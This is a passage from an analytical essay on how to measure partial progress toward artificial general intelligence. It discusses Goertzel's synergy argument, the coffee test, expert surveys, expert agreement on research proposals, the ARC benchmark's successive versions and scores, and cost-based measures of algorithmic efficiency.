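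Experts also made the opposite mistake of overestimating how much was already known. The Department began developing at least three of the systems after being assured that all the necessary science and technology existed. One was the Lance missile, for which about 41% of the events the team identified took place after development had started. The report attributes this kind of mistake to engineers judging advanced designs by extrapolating from past experience. The more advanced the design, the farther they have to extrapolate.

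## Arguments that no single number can measure partial progress in AI

The researchers who traced past inventions already knew which ones had worked. People who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, have to judge their progress before anyone knows which approach will succeed. Some of them doubt that any test score can measure that progress. The main alternative is expert judgement, which also has weaknesses.

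### Ten components that work only together

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggested that the nature of intelligence may make partial progress hard to measure. They were developing OpenCog, a design that combines several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. They thought researchers broadly accepted some tests for a finished AGI, such as whether a robot could get through university under the same rules as human students. But they knew of no good test for being a quarter or half of the way there.

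Goertzel and Wigmore's argument starts from *cognitive synergy*, the idea that general intelligence comes from several components working together. If a human-level system needs ten components, a system with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven may be able to do hardly anything. The number ten is only an illustration, and they expected that many different designs could work.

Synergy alone would produce a threshold effect, but a sensitive enough test might still detect the weak abilities of a system with seven components. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add the stronger assumption that, for any particular task, someone can write a much simpler program that does it better than six of the ten components could. A component that has to cooperate with nine others takes more work to build than one that runs alone, as they had found with OpenCog. On every test, a special-purpose program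 that does not lead to general intelligence would therefore beat a general system that is more than half finished.

They concluded that AGI developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They also wrote that they had proved nothing and would celebrate if anyone found a good measure.

The same reasoning could excuse a project that is making no progress. Suppose a system with seven good components fails a test 95% of the time, while a worthless system always fails. A failure then multiplies the odds that the project is sound by 0.95, so a funder learns almost nothing from it, but the funder also has no evidence that the project is sound. Goertzel accepted in the comments that developers can measure progress within their own design, although this will convince only people who already find the design plausible. Developers could offer stronger evidence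 by naming the components in advance and showing that each new one makes the others work better. If they had built eight of the ten and saw no such effect, outsiders could reasonably doubt that the synergy exists.

### Objections and replies

Readers proposed several tests that might avoid the problem. Russell Wallace suggested using many different tasks, since a system that does one perfectly may fail at everything else. Goertzel replied that a bundle of specialized programs would beat a general system on such a test until the general system was quite advanced. The ranking would also depend on how much weight each task received. Reporting a separate score for each ability avoids the need for weights, but a bundle of specialized programs could still score well.

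Another reader, Tim Tyler, considered intelligence testing a solved problem. Goertzel answered that tests for people work because human abilities tend to be correlated. A person who is good at verbal analogies is usually good at many other things, while a program written to solve analogies may have no other use.

Josh Jordan asked about the Hutter Prize, which is awarded for programs that compress a sample of Wikipedia text. A program that predicts the text better can compress it further, because it can store a word to which it gave probability *p* in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Goertzel expected people to make small gains by adjusting the statistics of existing compressors, which he thought would not lead towards AGI. He doubted that there was any feasible middle ground between such adjustments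 and a humanlike mind.

That reply is less convincing now, because developers train language models to make exactly this kind of prediction, and the models became useful for a wide range of tasks as their predictions improved. But the prize would not have measured most of this progress, because its rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed text, and large language models are far bigger than the text sample.

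Richard Loosemore wanted evidence of how a system had learned. A coffee-making robot would interest him only if it had a history of acquiring the skills that led up to making coffee. Goertzel pointed out that a programmer could build in all the skills and have the robot reveal them one at a time.

Goertzel saw more promise in judging how each system learned a varied set of unannounced tasks. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness. They would then improve in one large jump, an "AGI Sputnik Moment", and steadily after that.

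### Coffee, stories, school reading and video games

Goertzel and Wigmore listed four practical tests: making coffee in a strange house, understanding a story, completing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game. Some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass even one of them, while others thought special-purpose programs could. By late 2026, AI systems could do most of what three of the four tests require.

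The exception is the coffee test, which comes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that Goertzel co-wrote, gives the full rules. The robot starts at the front door and has to explain itself to a householder who has no connection with its makers. It then finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues thought most ten-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in various homes, and that the test would be extremely hard to cheat.

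No robot appears to have passed by December 2026, although robots can do parts of the task. The company Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso drinks for an entire day, and its *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that can combine skills it already has to use new kitchen appliances. Unfamiliar homes are still difficult. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence in February and found that tidying and folding laundry were the only household tasks in which robots had shown they could handle new homes and objects. Robots had shown single cooking skills, such as grilling meat, but none had attempted a complete recipe for a dish like pasta or salad. In *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, Shen and Du (2026) describe a robot that served bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment.

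Videos of household robots are weak evidence, because a person may be controlling the robot. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that Tau Robotics rented out a humanoid cleaner in San Francisco for $30 an hour while a human operator controlled it remotely. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in December the company's founder shared a video of one of its robots cooking a burger in a single take, at four times normal speed. The single take rules out cuts, but an operator could still have been controlling the robot.

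Poor manual dexterity is only part of the difficulty. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a trial from December 2025, a person did the physical work while the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave instructions. The model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help. The trial's author estimated that the job would take an experienced person about seven minutes, which is one such mistake per 2.3 minutes of an experienced person's work. More recent models may do better.

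Language models handle the two reading tests much more easily. They answer questions about long stories, interpret pictures and pass exams written for university students, so they should be able to pass an elementary reading exam. Adams and colleagues thought the curriculum's "text critic" role, in which a reader judges an author's purpose and looks for misinformation, was new to language researchers. Language models now do this routinely, though not always well. It is less clear how well they understand stories told on film.

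The closest thing to the video game test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% at its launch, according to R&D World. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, MindStudio reports, and 99.9% with additional OpenAI software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The video game test in the 2012 roadmap was broader, with games ranging from Pong to three-dimensional ones such as Half-Life.

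### Whether gradual gains refute the argument

General-purpose models did well on reading, stories and puzzle games while also improving at many other tasks. If Goertzel and Wigmore were right, special-purpose programs should have passed these tests first, so the result is strong evidence against the assumption that a simpler program will always beat an unfinished general system.

In a more direct comparison, from robotics, the Toyota Research Institute adapted a broadly trained model to particular tasks and tested it against models trained for a single task each. Rivière and Denain report that over 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the adapted model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. But they found that purpose-built systems work well for the simpler jobs that robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking. The assumption therefore holds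 for some tasks, but the argument works only if it holds for every task.

A defender of the argument could reply that language models' gradual gains are irrelevant because the models lack the necessary components and so are not unfinished AGIs. That may be true, but then nobody can tell which systems the argument covers until one of them succeeds, so the argument gives no guidance before then.

Goertzel's prediction of a sudden jump has been somewhat more accurate. The organizers of ARC-AGI-3 keep the scoring games private, which makes it similar to the test Goertzel wanted, and the best score rose from below 1% to 62.7% within a year. But it did not rise in a single jump, since MindStudio mentions earlier models that scored about 7.8% and 30%. Other tests had shown the same family of models improving for years.

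The weaker claim that one score is not enough doesn't depend on synergy. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes a 2019 workshop at Stanford University with more than 150 experts. Participants worried that benchmarks can be gamed and that comparisons with people often underestimate human performance. They wanted several measures, including how well a method transfers to new problems and how much data and computation it needs.

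### Six problems instead of a score

Some critics of language models would list the research problems that stand between current systems and AGI (one such list has six) instead of looking for a score. They would then read the research to judge the progress on each problem.

| Problem | What a system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | break a complex task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still |
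| Continual learning | keep learning after its developers release it |
| Learning from video | learn how the world works from moving pictures |
| Data efficiency | learn from a few examples, as people often do |
| Generalization | cope with situations unlike those in its training data |
| Reliability | succeed nearly every time |

On this view, language models have made no progress on any of the six, and AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. The argument for reading rather than counting is that a crude early measure can replace what it is meant to measure, as if psychologists defined happiness by how often people smile. The warning is fair, but the claim of no progress does not fit the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

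The claim holds up best for continual learning. A released language model normally keeps the same internal settings until its developers train it again, so it does not build up experience as an employee would. It can still learn within a single task. GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game by playing, and its score rose by 37 points when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. Physical Intelligence has also improved a robot model by training it on the robot's own attempts, but this still takes a separate round of training.

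Measured data efficiency depends on which data one counts. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar began learning the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 recordings of human games. The model Astra, using OpenAI's software, needed 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to R&D World. These games are much simpler than StarCraft, but Astra learned them from its own play. It had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it is efficient at learning something new but not when all its training data is counted. Robots still need a lot of practice. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train them.

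Reliability has improved too, though the published figures are somewhat uncertain. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares saved copies of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The first copies gave Astra a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Copies from a few hours later gave 2%, and the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of performance.

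Astra does much better than its predecessor on both sets of figures. If the rate is the share of answers with an invented claim, Sinha and colleagues' formula for consecutive steps gives the number of answers in a row that a model has an even chance of completing without an invented claim. That number is about 5 for the predecessor and 16 for Astra on the first set of figures, and about 7 and 34 on the later set. Neither model is near the 99.999% that some jobs require. Robots are further behind. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's success rate on a set of difficult household tasks averaged around 52%.

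A reader who asks only whether each problem is *solved* will see no progress on it until the end. The list then works like six all-or-nothing scores, which miss partial progress just as the factoring record does. The list would be more useful if its supporters said beforehand what would count as partial progress on each problem.

### How far experts thought their fields had come

Measuring progress by reading the research also requires readers who can judge it. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, began asking experienced researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Hanson explains in *AI Progress Estimate* that they had to judge the subfield as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because otherwise they might redefine it around whatever had gone well.

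The table shows some of the answers collected in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 20(1 − *f*)/*f* years to cover the rest.

| Subfield | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Years to go at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | not given | 80 |
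| Language | 2016 | 10% | faster | 180 |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | steady | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Human-understandable explanation | 2017 | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

Hanson asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfields had covered in the past 20 years, and inferred from their answers that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The survey was informal and included only about 15 people, mostly ones he met at conferences and other events. "Distance" also has no unit, and small differences in the answers change the estimate greatly, since an answer of 5% instead of 10% adds 200 years.

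The assumption of a steady pace matters even more. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years and its speed doubles every five years. It will cover the remaining 95% in about 21 years, compared with 380 at a steady pace. Four of the nine people who commented on the pace said it was increasing.

A larger survey gave very different results. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same calculation to Hanson's answers and to 107 answers from machine learning researchers in 2016. Counting from 2020, the median is 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 for the larger one. Experience explains part of the gap. In the 2016 survey, the median was 142 years for the eight researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield and 24 for those with less than ten. Newcomers may have overrated recent work or seen only the period when progress was fastest.

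Extrapolating from the 2013 answer at a steady pace implied that computers would not reach human level in language until about 2093, but language models already hold conversations that judges cannot reliably tell from human ones. The experts' sense of which subfields were further along was more useful. They put language well ahead of robotic grasping, and in December 2026 *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still treated a robot folding a single towel as news.

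Experts seem to predict better when the question names a definite event. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions in 2023 and judged them, taken together, about right. Wording can still distort the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* cites a survey in which rewording the question changed people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

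### How often experts agree

If experts can tell which research matters, they should at least tend to agree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. They had a language model write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

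Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Agreement was 53% before discussion, about what chance would give, and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not help. It reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers had discussed the proposals and also reported strong confidence.

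The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%. The estimate mixes scores from different people, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from the clearest cases, so they don't measure how often experts agree about research in general.

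Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading could fix those. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Disagreement over how to weigh these resembles what David Chapman described among people who judge AI by different criteria, and more facts may not settle it.

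*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) found similar disagreement. Three graduate students with reviewing experience judged each pair of proposals, one written by a specially trained model and the other drawn from a published paper. They were unanimous in only 5 to 12% of cases, depending on the criterion. Three people choosing at random between "better", "worse" and "tied" would be unanimous 11% of the time.

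In a discussion of *TASTE*, a reader worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the conversation. Someone who has followed a problem for years may judge it much better, although Project Hindsight found that close colleagues also disagreed sharply about work that later proved important. Agreement is also different from accuracy, because the benchmark's correct answers are the researchers' own preferences. A proposal that most of them disliked might still have produced the better result.

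## ARC: a test built to reward new ideas

Experts disagree too often for their judgement to replace public tests, so some researchers have tried to build better tests. One of the best-known attempts is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019. Chollet wanted a score that developers could raise only by making systems better at learning, not by giving them more knowledge or practice. Scores stayed low for almost five years and then jumped within months, but people disagree about why.

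### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. Leaving out the weights for different tasks, the measure is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)]

If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is the more intelligent.

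On this view, a high score on a task that developers know in advance proves little, because they can raise the score by writing their own knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. Chollet's extreme example is a program that records every situation it meets along with the right action, then copies the action from the most similar situation on record. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game but would learn nothing useful for a different one.

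OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned the game, and probably has the general ability to learn other things too. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell assumed that a chess program would need the same general abilities, such as planning and several kinds of learning, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without them.

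### What a puzzle looks like

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains several small shapes, and the second grid shows only the shape that appears most often. The test-taker has to infer this rule from the pairs. They then get a new first grid and have to draw the second one, choosing its size and the colour of every square. The original rules allowed three tries and gave no credit for a nearly correct grid.

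Chollet couldn't measure a system's prior knowledge and experience directly, so he tried to hold them constant. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world, only ideas he thought people have from birth or soon after, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, shown in only a few examples. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 400 were for training and 400 for public evaluation, and Chollet kept the other 200 private so developers couldn't prepare for them.

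The original evidence on human performance was limited. At least one of three people with high IQs, working independently, had solved each puzzle, and Chollet reported that untrained people could solve most of them. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't establish a typical person's score. Chollet also acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test, and that the set of puzzles might be small enough for unintelligent shortcuts to work. He called his claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative".

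### Five slow years

The table gives the main results on the first two versions. All the hidden puzzles are unpublished. Contest entries run offline, but companies' models usually run on the companies' own servers, so the organizers test those models on a separate "semi-private" set of hidden puzzles.

| Date | System | Version | Hidden puzzles | Public puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
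| 2020 | First contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | | contest limit |
| 2024 | MindsAI, top contest score | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | | contest limit |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 preview, 6 attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 (hidden) |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 (hidden) |
| 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | | $0.20 |
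| December 2025 | Poetiq, using GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | | 75% | under $8 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | | contest limit |

The 2020 winner tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024. Language models did worst. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet's analysis in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test. Brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, probably by pooling many programs.

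Chollet took these results as evidence that scaling up language models was not producing general intelligence. In his account, the models absorb millions of small programs from human text and retrieve whichever one fits the question. This can make them very good at familiar tasks, but they could not combine those programs into a new one for a new problem.

The score alone couldn't establish that. ARC gives credit only when the whole grid is correct, so if errors were independent, a model that got each square of a 10-by-10 grid right 97% of the time would solve only about 5% of such puzzles, while one at 99% would solve 37%. In practice, a model that misreads the rule gets many squares wrong at once, so the slow years were probably not just a result of this scoring method, though the percentage of puzzles solved couldn't rule out such an effect.

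### What caused the jump in 2024?

Several methods improved on the old scores during 2024. MindsAI kept training its model on the examples in each new puzzle. Jeremy Berman reached 53% by having the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs and then improving the best ones over many rounds, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. OpenAI's o1, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), scored at most 32%. On 20 December, ARC Prize published the results for a preview of o1's successor, o3.

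Chollet credited o3's results to a new method. He wrote that nobody could have got them by giving GPT-4 more computation, and that "architecture is everything". He suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged which were promising, in effect writing a new program in words for each puzzle. He admitted that this was speculation. He also said o3 was not a general intelligence because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

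More computation could also explain o3's improvement over GPT-4o. In both settings ARC Prize tested, o3 generated about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Raising the number of attempts from 6 to 1,024 cut its failures on the hidden puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, so most of the improvement had already appeared at six attempts. But even six attempts used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, so the comparison with GPT-4o changes both the method and the amount of computation. Berman's result also suggests that older models could do more with extra computation than Chollet implied, if someone found a good way to use it.

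The third explanation is practice, since OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. Chollet had published those puzzles partly for this purpose, so the training was allowed, and each hidden puzzle still had its own rule to work out. The scores on public and hidden puzzles were also fairly close, given that chance alone could move a score on 100 hidden puzzles by about four points. However, ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped.

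A partial answer came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. The company confirmed to ARC Prize that this was not the model it had previewed in December. The released model used less computation and, by OpenAI's account, had no reinforcement training on ARC puzzles. The technology news site The Decoder reported that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. So a reasoning model apparently could solve about half of the puzzles without special practice, ten times as many as GPT-4o. This suggests that the new method accounts for most, but not all, of the preview's improvement over GPT-4o. The other 23 points of the preview's lower score may have come from practice, computation or other differences between the two models, which outsiders can't separate.

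The costs are less certain than the scores. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize later listed the same run at $66,772 because it assumed a higher price per token. At the price ARC Prize now uses for the hidden puzzles, the run would cost about $8,900. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

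### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize was already preparing a second version, because the first was close to saturation even without o3. A combination of many contest entries that used little computation could solve 81% of the private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that required more complicated combinations of rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the new version was also meant to resist systems that had beaten the first by using huge amounts of computation. Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released version of o3 scored below 3%.

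Contest entrants could spend only about $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best of that year's 1,455 teams had solved 24% of the private set at 20 cents per puzzle. That month, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with software built around OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Poetiq used different puzzles and spent up to 40 times as much on each.

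The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described Poetiq's 75% as well beyond human level. This seems to conflict with Chollet's 95% for humans, unless the article meant an average person and Chollet meant an able one. "Human level" on ARC can also mean the score of a group in which at least one person solved each puzzle, which is 100% by definition.

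*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private set within the contest's limits. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the competition's first Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The organizers had already decided that this would be ARC-AGI-2's last contest.

### ARC-AGI-3

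The first two versions tested only static reasoning, since the examples contained everything a solver needed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives this as the reason for a new format. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games in which the player has to explore, work out the goal, remember what happened and plan.

Scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score as

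level score = (actions by a good human player / actions by the AI system)²

If the person took 10 actions and the system took 20, the system scores 25% for the level. This scoring method fits Chollet's definition better than counting solved puzzles, because it measures how quickly a system learns during the test. It also pushes scores towards zero, since a system that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as a person would score 1%.

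Early scores were close to zero. Even in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for such a capable model. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI blamed much of the gap on the test setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tripling the model's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around the model.

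ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With a "provider adapter", software from the model's provider also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
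| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | not reported |

The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The choice of setup changes the score by 30 to 48 points, much more than the 7.6-point difference between the two versions of Astra in the standard setup.

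The runs that scored higher also cost less. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000 for the whole test, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A standard run at a lower reasoning effort scored only 38.6% but cost $48,000, because the model needed more actions. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Contest entries, which run offline with much less computing power, reached 72.56% by December, but nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize for this version.

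### Did the score follow the ideas?

ARC Prize argues that its benchmark pinpointed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and the evidence for this is good. ARC scores rose from 5% to 32% to 76% within a year as developers moved from ordinary language models to reasoning models. A rise in exam scores would not have shown that anything new had happened, because language models had been getting better at exams for years.

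ARC has also brought out ideas from people with very small budgets, and it is one of the few AI benchmarks where a hobbyist's idea can compete with a large company's model. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the public puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combining their program with the 2025 winner's raised the score on the contest leaderboard to 31.5%.

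But these small successes make the slow years harder to interpret. In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine learning technique could make real headway on ARC, yet Vakde's network is a transformer, a type that dates from 2017. Some of the delay may have been because few people were working on the test. The contest received 47 papers in 2024, 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026.

ARC scores also understated the progress in language models during the slow years. The improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-4o added only five points, but they probably helped make the later methods work. By Chollet's account, o3 used a language model to guide a search, and Berman's method also relied on a good language model. Chollet was right in 2024 that scaling needed an additional idea, but someone who looked only at ARC that spring might have gone further and wrongly concluded that language models were a dead end.

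The rise on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence that the score moves when a new idea arrives. The winning score went from 24% to 91% in a year, but no single invention seems to explain the increase. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22% on one of the leaderboards. Frieder compressed a newer open language model to fit the contest's hardware, and several copies of the model wrote and tested programs while another revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices that worked together. A large jump on ARC can therefore come from good engineering and a better underlying model, without a new idea on the scale of reasoning models.

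### Replacing the test

The charge that the organizers move the goal whenever AI succeeds is partly unfair, because work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before o3. In the 2019 paper, Chollet promised to add new puzzles and criticized his own format as too closed and all-or-nothing. He suggested an interactive test that would measure how much feedback a system needed, and ARC-AGI-3 is close to that. The earlier versions remain available, so researchers can still compare old and new systems on them.

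The designers of each ARC version chose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI systems, so new models start with low scores by design. A low initial score shows that the designers found a weakness, but not how serious it is or how long it will take to fix. Scores from different versions also don't form a single series, because 24% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't mean less ability than 55% on ARC-AGI-1.

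Chollet says general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, how long each version of ARC lasts is more informative than any single score. The first lasted about five years before o3 passed 75%. The second lasted less than two years before contest entries passed 85% on the private set, and the third lasted just over five months before a system using a provider adapter reached 99.9%. Each version has lasted less time than the one before, though the thresholds and conditions differ and far more people now work on the problem.

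Even a version of ARC that nobody could beat might not measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. This worry is more pressing now that AI systems have near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 while robots still can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The scores also don't account for a model's training data, which Chollet's definition of intelligence includes in the denominator.

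*PotARCin* (2026) keeps the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but also tests whether a model that has found a puzzle's rule can reuse it in closely related tasks. ARC Prize is instead developing a fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will require systems to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, ARC-AGI-4 will no longer fit Chollet's rule for recognizing general intelligence.

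## Holding the score fixed and measuring the cost

Researchers can fix a level of performance and measure how much computation, data, money or time each new system needs to reach it, instead of replacing a test, as ARC's designers have done twice. These amounts can keep falling even after a test is saturated.

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* that AI researchers tracked performance but ignored most of the resources needed to achieve it. They listed eight resources that a system may need: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network use and time. Users value these differently. A large company may gladly pay for far more computation to get a slightly better result, while a student can't afford to.

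They therefore proposed plotting performance against cost and keeping only the systems that no other system beats on both. This set is called the *Pareto front*. Suppose program A scores 90 for $100, B scores 85 for $20 and C scores 80 for $50. C is not on the front, because B is both better and cheaper. If a new program then scores 85 for $5, the front moves, although the highest score is still 90.

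Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied this to DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero played better than the first AlphaGo, used less computation and learned without human games, so the older program dropped off the front. AlphaZero, which followed AlphaGo Zero, was not on the front for Go, but they still counted it as a breakthrough because it also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. They would also keep funding methods that are slightly worse than the leading one but very different from it, in case it stalls. Their main difficulty was missing information. Of the papers on the 20 Atari-playing systems they examined, most reported computation only in part and none described the hardware.

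### How fast the cost falls

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If the computation needed each year is one sixth of the previous year's amount, a task that takes 1,000 units now will take about 167 after one year, 28 after two, and 4.6 after three.

An early estimate used the 2012 image classifier AlexNet as the fixed target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to train a program to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The computation needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

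Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, lists several, including results from two studies that Ho co-wrote. The last column applies each central figure to the task that requires 1,000 units.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation | Range | Units needed after three years |
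|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 37 |
| 2025 study, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 4.6 |
| 2025 study, alternative method | 20-fold | 7 to 40 | 0.1 |
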